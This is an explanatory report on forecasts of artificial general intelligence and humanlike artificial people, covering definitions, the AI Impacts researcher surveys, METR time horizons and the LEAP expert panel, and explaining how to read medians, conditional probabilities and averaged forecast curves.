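# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence and of artificial people: what is expected when, and how reliable the dates are

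## What would count as AGI, and what as an artificial person?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled people across nearly all mental work. An artificial person would be a machine with a general human-level mind, a capable humanlike body, and a look and manner that pass for human. Most published forecasts are about AGI, but readers often picture an artificial person, so dates for AGI circulate as dates for artificial people.

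*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) credits Mark Gubrud with the first use of the term AGI, in 1997, for systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Neither man's definition makes clear whether an AGI must be able to do physical tasks.

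Definitions have multiplied since, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, lists eight. Even a single term can have two definitions. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) meant machines that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The later surveys by the research group AI Impacts use a much stricter definition, under which unaided machines must do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers.

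### Four targets

The least demanding forecasts are of narrow gains, meaning progress on one task or benchmark. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports researchers' forecasts for 39 of these, from folding laundry to wiring a new house, collected in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. A robot that folds laundry well may still be unable to load a dishwasher, so a forecast date for folding laundry applies only to that task. Such a robot would lack transfer, the ability to handle objects, rooms and tasks that were not in its training.

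AGI for mental work only is a much bigger step, and researchers disagree about how to measure it. One approach is to test the mind directly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and adapts its tests from the ones psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% is AGI. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, so that the score reflects the mind and not the quality of its motors and sensors. On this test GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Later models have overtaken those two. A system with full marks on everything except a zero for memory storage would score 90% and still not be AGI.

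Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also divide the mind into ten faculties. They compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, and they report a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of a total score. They include motor movements only as one kind of output, alongside speech and text.

The other approach judges AI by the jobs it can do. Panellists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had to imagine affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which definition is used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of definitions and concludes that the AI systems of 2025 fail the psychological one,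 because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities and those systems' abilities were very uneven.

Including all physical work raises the bar again. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the technology behind robots that learn, treats this as a separate goal called "Physical AGI", meaning a system that acts effectively across different tasks, surroundings and bodies, and learns what it can't yet do without engineers redesigning it for each job. Some researchers include physical ability in AGI itself. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (2025) counts walking and grasping among the foundations of general ability, along with sight and language.

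The AI Impacts definitions also include physical work, since high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task and full automation of labour (FAOL) covers every occupation. Grace and colleagues think respondents may have considered physical work when asked about occupations but forgotten it when asked about tasks. Neither milestone requires machines with a human shape. FAOL requires only that people *could* build machines for each occupation, so a driverless combine harvester, a surgical arm and a robotic kitchen might each cover a different part.

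An artificial person is the most demanding target because a single body must have all the skills of one human being and withstand close scrutiny day after day. In one respect it is easier than full physical automation, because no human being can do every job and an artificial person doesn't need to either.

### What an artificial person would need

The phrase "artificial person" has no agreed definition, and lawyers already use it to mean a company. The nearest scholarly idea is the Total Turing Test. In Alan Turing's original test of 1950, a human questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. *React to This (RTT)* (2025) explains that the total version requires a robot that can do everything a real person can do in the physical world, including talking.

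The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad uses the label T2 for a machine with all human verbal capacities and T3 for one with all human verbal and bodily capacities. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he insists that the machine have every one of these capacities and that no normal person be able to tell its performance from a normal person's. He is less strict about missing senses, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, meets his standard. A face and skin that pass for human would be a further requirement, because T3 concerns only what the machine can do.

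That gives five parts, and AGI for mental work would supply only some of them.

| Part | What it involves | Would mental-only AGI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | Knowledge, reasoning, planning, learning | Yes, by definition |
| Dexterous, mobile body | Hands, legs, touch sensors, fast control of movement | No. It might plan the movements, but the hardware is separate |
| Power supply | Enough energy on board to move and compute for hours | No |
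| Humanlike face and skin | Materials and fine motion that look right up close | No |
| Social conduct over months | Tact, a memory of shared events, natural timing and gaze | In part |

Definitions of AGI cover only part of the social conduct expected of an artificial person. Burnell and colleagues count social cognition among their ten faculties, and the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues cover natural conversation and the ability to work out what someone else believes. A system that passed would probably be pleasant to talk to by telephone, but to pass for human for long it would also need long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Social conduct is also partly physical, and software alone cannot pass tests of physical behaviour in person. *React to This (RTT)* reviews experiments which found that how much a robot's reaction times vary affects whether people can tell it from a human,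 and other researchers have built tests around gaze and gesture.

Several existing products have some of the features of an artificial person. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, whatever its intelligence or looks. A humanoid companion is a humanoid robot meant for company or care as well as chores. An AI companion is software that people use for company, and it has no body.

Most forecasts in this field are about what machines will be able to do, not whether they will be conscious or have legal rights. Consciousness is separate from ability. In *What It Feels Like To Hear Voices* (2008), Harnad argues that a robot could live among people for a lifetime without anyone telling the difference and still feel nothing. Legal rights are separate too, because they depend on what courts and legislatures decide.

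### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast gives the probability, for each year, that the event will have happened by then. These probabilities form a curve. Grace and colleagues estimated each researcher's curve by asking for three pairs of a year and a probability and fitting a smooth curve to them. A forecaster's median is the year when the curve reaches 50%, and the quartiles are the years when it reaches 25% and 75%.

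*When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, shows the usual format. In February 2025 the forecasters' combined median was April 2030, with quartiles at October 2026 and April 2038. The dates have moved since, but the distribution has a typical shape, with a much longer tail on the late side. The forecasters put 1.7% of the probability after 2199. Quoting only the 2030 median would leave out the one-in-four chance of a date after April 2038.

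"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group, which causes some confusion. Grace and colleagues calculated their headline years by averaging all the individual curves and finding where the average crosses 50%, so those years are not exactly a median in either sense. The answers also depended on the form of the question. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and the other half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. For HLMI, the people given fixed years put the 50% point twice as far away as those given fixed probabilities did.

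Some forecasts are conditional, meaning that they assume the event happens at all. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. *If* it does come by then, the median year was 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. It is tempting to report this as "a 50% chance by 2050", but the condition has to go back in:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
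- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

So the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, because the middle answers to two questions need not come from the same expert.)

Forecasts also depend on their resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether and when the event has happened. The institute's question resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. Strictly, it is a forecast of expert opinion, and the panel could agree years after AGI arrives or before it does. Metaculus has to write concrete, checkable conditions instead, and Sarma and colleagues think that this narrows the target and probably makes the platform's dates earlier.

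They also separate three moments that a date alone can leave unclear: when a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company; when it enters widely used products; and when it measurably changes the economy or society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, although software can spread much faster than wiring.

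### The time horizon

Forecasts from trends need something to measure, and for AI the most influential measure is the time horizon. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where the length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form,

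$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success drops off. At $t = h$ the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter; with $\beta = 1$ it would be a quarter of $h$.

An AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works alone for two hours. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

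Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that a tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure even as they grow.

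The tasks are mainly software work. One of the measure's inventors, writing for METR (2026), reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### One world, two dates

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must be able to do physical work. A system might do all office work for less than human staff cost, yet be unable to clear a table because no robot it could control can stack wet plates in an unfamiliar kitchen. This system would be AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition but not by the standard of *Physical AI*. It would also fail any test of AGI based on household chores.

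Suppose two forecasters agree about what will happen. Both expect a system that can do office work in 2032 and a machine that can clear any table in 2055 (the years are invented). When a journalist asks them when AGI will arrive, one has office work in mind and answers 2032, while the other thinks a general intelligence should also be able to clear a dinner table and answers 2055. They disagree only about the meaning of "AGI", but the headline reports a 23-year gap between experts. Neither has given a date for an artificial person, which both might expect later still.

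Two forecasters can also both answer 2040 when one means a system that can do office work and the other means one that can also do physical tasks, so their agreement hides a large dispute about robots. But Sarma and colleagues point out that even when the definition is fixed, people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different dates. If both forecasters were asked again using the same written criteria, with physical tasks either included or excluded, their answers would show whether they disagree about the definition or the timing.

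## When do AI researchers expect machines to match people at mental and physical work?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences answered the latest survey, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved such a problem in 2026, and in November an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

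The surveys are better known for their forecasts of two much broader milestones. In 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2116. Both milestones cover mental and physical work, and their definitions are nearly the same, so a gap of 69 years is odd. The gap probably doesn't show how far robots lag behind software, so it is unlikely to be even a rough guide to how long after AGI an artificial person might arrive.

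| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in late 2019 that included some of the 2016 respondents. Its respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The forecast date for HLMI and similar milestones hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

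### Who answered

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published papers instead of choosing experts by reputation. In 2022 it invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions stayed nearly identical, and Grace and colleagues found that adding venues had no notable effect on opinion.

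These researchers know a lot about machine learning, but they aren't trained forecasters, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. The typical respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. None of the six venues specialises in robotics, which matters for the dates on physical work. A researcher who trains language models may know no more than an informed outsider about how long a robot hand lasts before it breaks.

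The response rate of 15% looks low. People who think a great deal about advanced AI may be the most likely to reply, and they may also expect it sooner. In October 2025, AI Impacts defended the survey, explaining that it had kept the topic out of the invitation, paid people to take part, announced the survey beforehand and sent many reminders. It also cited Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, published in 2025, had a response rate of 4%.

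AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied in 2023, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that traits such as age or country skewed the sample, but the results could still be biased, because nobody knows what dates the 85% who did not reply would have given. Forecasts did vary somewhat with background, and respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

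To keep the survey short, AI Impacts assigned most questions at random, so 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so the smaller numbers don't mean that people skipped the difficult questions, as some readers have assumed. Because the assignment was random, differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates.

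### What the questions said

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same standard to every occupation. People who estimated a date for HLMI also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". A respondent who expects HLMI in 2047 may therefore still expect offices to be full of people in 2050. Both also exclude any part of the work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a member of a jury, the survey's example. This rules out some of what people want from a companion. If a patient prefers a human nurse because she is human, that part of nursing doesn't count towards either milestone.

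The form of the question also affected the answers. People given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, at about 2040. People given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, put it 34 years away, at about 2057. AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight to get 2047.

One possible reason for the difference is that someone asked for the year when the probability reaches 90% has to accept that the event is very likely, and then tends to choose a year they can imagine, while someone given three fixed years can enter a low probability for all three and never commit to a date. The wording changes the answer by 17 years, more than the well-known shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift still looks real, because AI Impacts used both versions of the question in both surveys, and even the later of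 the two 2023 answers (34 years) was sooner than the combined 2022 answer (37 years).

### How single answers become one curve

The curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each respondent's three answers is a gamma distribution, a flexible shape that statisticians often use for waiting times. It gives the chance that the event has happened within $t$ years as

$$F(t) = \int_0^t \frac{x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\,dx$$

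where $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability come to 1. The headline year is the one in which the average of all $n$ respondents' curves reaches 50%:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

An average forecast can hide strong disagreement. If three researchers give HLMI a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2045, the average is 50%, which a headline might report as researchers thinking HLMI is as likely as not by then. Only one of the three thinks so, and the other two disagree strongly with each other. The average would be the same if all three had said 50%.

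The real answers are much more like the first group than the second. AI Impacts says in its summary of the 2023 results that "individuals disagreed a lot". The respondents may not have realised how much. When AI Impacts asked some of them how far their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said not much and only 10% said a lot. The narrower band on the survey's graph reflects a more precise average, due to the larger sample in 2023, rather than growing agreement.

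Averaging curves also gives different results from averaging years. Suppose three researchers have 50% points 10, 20 and 200 years away, and each has the simplest gamma curve ($k = 1$, under which the chance of the event is the same every year until it happens). The middle answer is 20 years and the mean is about 77 years, but the averaged curve crosses 50% after about 25 years. It doesn't reach 90% for nearly 350 years because the third researcher's curve rises so slowly. The other two curves reach virtually 100% long before then.

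In 2024 Tom Adamczewski re-examined these choices in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and suggested four changes. He is most confident about showing the full range of answers next to the headline result. He also tried taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean. If three researchers say 90%, 80% and 10%, for example, the mean is 60% and the median is 80%. Using the median changed the survey's results a lot, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. The median keeps a few extreme answers from shifting the result, but it also hides the fact that some researchers hold those views.

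His third change, fitting more flexible curves than the gamma, made very little difference overall. But the FAOL date has one weakness that no curve can fix. In 2023 the year 2116 was 93 years away, and respondents who were asked about fixed years usually gave no probability for anything beyond 50 years, so the rest of their curve is extrapolation. For example, if someone gives FAOL a 6% chance within 10 years, 11% within 20 and 25% within 50, a simple gamma curve fits those answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after 120 years. Slightly higher answers of 7%, 13% and 30% would bring the 50% point forward to 97 years.

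So a change of five percentage points can move a distant date by more than 20 years, which makes the 48-year drop in the FAOL date between 2022 and 2023 less dramatic than it sounds. The drop was still statistically significant (p = 0.0052) when Grace and colleagues tested it among the people given fixed probabilities. But the year 2116 can't be relied on to within a decade, or even several decades.

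The fourth change, pooling HLMI with FAOL, depends on why the two dates differ. The forecasts for single tasks give some clues.

### Dates for single tasks

In the 2023 survey, each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four of 39 narrow tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues name six tasks that researchers expected to take longer than ten years, so researchers gave the others at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033.

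| Task | Kind of work | 50% date in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment processing site from scratch | Coding | by 2028 |
| Write a song that passes for a hit artist's new one | Creative | by 2028 |
| Fold laundry | Physical | by 2033 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Physical | by 2033 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | Physical | by 2033 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | Coding and research | 2035 |
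| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | Physical | 2040 |
| Research and write such a paper | Writing and research | 2042 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | Mathematics | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Mathematics | 2050 |

Researchers expected machines to master some physical tasks before some mental ones. They thought a robot would fold laundry and win a road race years before AI proved a theorem worth publishing, and that machines would rewire a house before they wrote a good research paper. The 2016 respondents expected a similar order, with laundry in about 2022, LEGO assembly in about 2024, the 5 km race in about 2028 and a bestselling novel in 2049. The 2016 forecast for laundry had already passed when the 2023 respondents again predicted a future date for it.

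This is limited evidence, because only a handful of the 39 tasks are physical, and one laboratory could prepare for most of those with one robot. Wiring a new home is the exception, since the electrician has to climb, drill, crawl and improvise in an unfamiliar building, and it got by far the latest date of the physical tasks. No task on the list involves caring for someone or passing for human, so none of these dates is a forecast of an artificial person.

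The task dates also moved much less than the general ones. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the tasks in both 2022 and 2023. Researchers gave earlier dates for 21 of them and later dates for 11, and the average change was one year, compared with 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL. The events of 2023 seem to have changed researchers' general sense of how fast AI was advancing. If researchers had learned something definite about what AI could do, the task dates should have moved too. Most respondents did say that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time in it.

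Researchers expected HLMI, meaning machines that beat human workers at every task, by 2047, but expected machines to solve a famous open problem in mathematics only by 2050. The two forecasts are strictly compatible, since HLMI only requires machines to outdo human workers, and no human had solved those problems either. Still, the gap suggests that people who gave a date for "every task" hadn't gone through the difficult ones.

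### Why the FAOL date is 69 years later

Researchers gave FAOL a much lower probability than HLMI of arriving by any given year, although its probability should be about the same or higher. An occupation is most naturally understood as a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do every task in the bundle can do the job, so FAOL should arrive with HLMI or very soon after. Researchers' answers in 2016 and 2022 showed the same pattern, with gaps of more than 60 years each time, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

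HLMI covers *every* task, and running a school well is a task. It includes noticing which of the timetables, budgets and difficult conversations matters today, so HLMI covers a head teacher's job even if that job is more than the sum of its parts. The definitions alone therefore don't explain the gap of 69 years, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what does.

Their suggestion that respondents remember physical work only when asked about occupations is plausible. "Task" sounds like something done on a screen, whereas three of the four occupations that respondents had to give dates for before FAOL involve physical work (truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson). If this fully explained the gap, 2047 would be a date for mental work and 2116 a date for robots.

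The survey has evidence against that explanation. Just before the FAOL question, respondents had to name an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. If they had robots in mind, they would probably have named plumbers, carers and builders. The most popular category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom do work with their hands, came third with 56, ahead of management (49) and the arts, design, entertainment, sport and media (39). Researchers may have been flattering their own profession, and the fourth occupation whose automation they had just forecast was AI researcher. Even so, most of them don't seem to have been thinking about physical work. The forecasts for individual tasks also fit the explanation badly, since researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able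 to do even the wiring of a house by 2040, 76 years before FAOL.

Confusion about deployment probably explains more. Replacing all human workers takes much longer than building machines that could do their jobs, because firms have to buy the machines, regulators have to allow them and customers have to accept them. Respondents are meant to ignore these delays, but the phrase "full automation of labour" (FAOL) suggests a world in which machines have already replaced workers. Even Sarma and colleagues, in a review of these forecasts, describe FAOL as something that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the opposite of what the question says. If specialists can misread the question this way, so can the researchers who answer the survey.

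A little of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts may arise because only the HLMI question includes the assumption that research continues without major disruption. Respondents dating FAOL were free to allow for a war, a collapse or a ban. Suppose they thought HLMI had an 80% chance of arriving by 2116 without such a disruption. For the assumption alone to explain the gap, the risk of disruption would have to lower that chance to 50%, so they would have to put the chance of a disruption that prevents HLMI at more than a third. Some people may believe this, but nothing in the survey suggests that it is the usual view.

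The remaining possible explanation is the order in which people thought. Before dating FAOL, respondents had considered four occupations and then looked for one of the hardest to automate. Those who dated HLMI had done neither. Full automation isn't complete until the last occupation can be automated, so someone who has just picked a very late one will give the date for that occupation, whereas someone who reads "every task" may think of typical tasks.

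Considering many cases separately can by itself lower a person's probability estimate. If ten occupations each have a 90% chance of being automatable by 2050, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten will be is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chances are far from independent, since the same advance in AI would help with many jobs at once, so the true figure would be a good deal higher. But a respondent who considers the jobs one by one, and finds an obstacle in each, could easily arrive at a low estimate.

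Order of thinking also fits the odd result for mathematics, where people seem not to have considered the hard cases when they dated HLMI. This explanation and the confusion about deployment are the most convincing, and neither has much to do with robots. Physical work may still account for part of the 69-year gap, but there is no way to tell how much.

Researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2037, a gap of only ten years. The gap is much wider for later dates, where the FAOL forecasts depend more on extrapolation.

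Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and pooling the answers, much as AI Impacts already pools the answers from fixed years and fixed probabilities. The combined 50% date would fall between 2047 and 2116. The case for pooling is that journalists nearly always quote only the HLMI date, and so report the more optimistic half of what researchers said. But if many FAOL respondents were forecasting deployment, pooling would combine forecasts of two different events, and the resulting date would apply to neither. Adamczewski is only moderately confident in the idea.

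An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. AI Impacts could ask some people to name the hardest task they can think of before they forecast a date for HLMI, and drop the warm-up for some of those who forecast a date for FAOL. It could also explicitly tell half of each group to count physical work and the other half to leave it out. The difference between those halves' forecasts would show how much later researchers expect machines to match people at physical work than at mental work, which none of the four surveys was designed to measure.

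## What do forecasting panels, open platforms and the public expect?

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Its AGI question covers only mental work, and its experts' median year is 2050 if AGI arrives this century. Forecasters on the open platform Metaculus expect "general AI" about twenty years sooner, in April 2030, even though their version includes a test for robots. Metaculus forecasters have also predicted when there will be a robot that the public can't tell from a human being, which is the closest any of these forecasts comes to an artificial person. Their median in autumn 2025 was 2056.

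### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. *Introducing LEAP* divides them into 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Only 20 of them come from the five companies the institute treats as the leaders in AI, which include OpenAI and Anthropic. Roboticists have no group of their own. The institute also questions 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

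The institute chooses LEAP's experts for their standing, whereas AI Impacts invites everyone who has published at certain venues, so LEAP depends more on someone's judgement of who counts as an expert. But the institute can go back to the same people, so it can tell a change of mind from a change in who replied. Panellists also explain their answers (they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves), and many of the questions resolve within a few years, so the institute can score the answers.

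Experts in different professions made similar forecasts. The institute compared every pair of expert groups on each question with a clear direction in the first three waves. Differences were statistically significant in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists weren't noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in the industry weren't noticeably more excited. But the panel included only 20 people from the leading companies, too few to show whether people inside those companies expect faster progress than everyone else.

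Individuals disagreed a great deal. On whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, the median expert gave a 60% chance, but the top quarter gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter 30% or less. (It took AI until 2026.)

### The panel's AGI date

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For its AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute specified a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

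- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues in 2025) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this definition strict, because one occupation that AI can't yet do is enough to delay the date. A system that existed only in a laboratory also wouldn't qualify until somebody sold it, however capable it was. The definition is lenient in other ways. It excludes mainly physical occupations, such as surgeon, cook and electrician, and it allows an AGI to cost five times as much as the person it replaces, whereas HLMI and FAOL both require machines to be cheaper than people.

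The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that AGI comes before 2100, and they gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. For it to reach 50%, the conditional curve has to reach

$$\frac{0.50}{0.80} = 62.5\%$$

which is halfway between its median, 2050, and its upper quartile, 2065. If the curve is roughly straight between those years, the overall median falls in 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047, so their chance of AGI by 2047 is 40% too.

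LEAP's overall median, in the late 2050s, is about ten years later than the date AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. This seems surprising, because HLMI includes physical work and LEAP's AGI doesn't, and because AI advanced quickly between the two surveys. Several differences in the questions push LEAP's date back. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale, while AI Impacts told its respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. AI Impacts also told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, whereas LEAP's panellists could allow for a war or a ban. The respondents differ too, since most LEAP experts don't do machine learning research. It's hard to say how much each difference matters, but together they evidently delay the date by more than leaving out physical work brings it forward.

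Another complication is that the panel itself decides by majority when AGI has arrived. This is a sensible way to handle such a broad concept, because nobody is going to test an AI in every non-physical occupation. But experts who disagree about AGI now may still disagree once a qualifying system exists. LEAP is also due to end in 2028, so anyone who answers 2050 has to imagine the opinions of a future panel, which may have different members.

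### The dispute over the scenario question

A similar method led to a mistake in LEAP's first report. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer, completes years of research in days or weeks and independently develops cures for cancer. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario as the closest to reality. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute then mistakenly reported the 23% as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress.

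A reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* that a scenario can be the closest of three without coming true, so the figure was at most the chance that "rapid" would be the best match. The reader also pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but not 55%.

The error matters because experts with very different beliefs could give the same answer. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate but that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of a boom so obvious that every panellist would choose "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Both would answer 23%, though only the second thinks rapid progress could happen.

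The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording in the report and the post. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question doesn't have this flaw. Panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree, which is a real probability, although it is about people's opinions.

### What the panel expects before AGI

The panel gives much earlier dates for narrower abilities. The median expert expects that by 2030 AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The superforecasters' median is 2028 and the public's is 2037. Experts and superforecasters both expect about twenty years between this milestone and an AI that outperforms professionals at nearly all mental work. People who forecast AGI by extrapolating the time horizon usually expect a much shorter gap.

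The groups also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of 2026, and their medians were all between 3 and 4 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

The panel's expectations for AI's overall effect on society have risen slightly. The institute measures them on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of human beings at level 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast for AI's level in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages include only people who answered both times, so new panellists can't explain the rise. No similar comparison is available for the AGI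 date, because the question about AI's impact was the first that the institute had repeated.

One of the early waves covered companionship. The median expert predicted that 15% of adults would use AI at least daily for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships by 2030, up from 6% in 2025. The forecast for 2040 was 30%. These forecasts are about habits and don't depend on any new ability or on a robot body, since the software already exists. The category is broad enough to include someone who asks a chatbot for advice every evening after a row at home, so the 2040 figure doesn't mean that 30% of adults will have an AI friend or partner. Still, the panel expects daily emotional use of AI to be common ten years before its conditional median for AGI.

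In spring 2026, 68% of the experts and 67% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 51% of the superforecasters.

The institute covered robotics in a separate wave, and robots play no part in the AGI date. The early waves did cover driverless cars, which the median expert expected to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States by the end of 2030, compared with 0.27% at the end of 2024. That is rapid growth for a physical machine, although driving is a single job and doesn't require a machine with hands.

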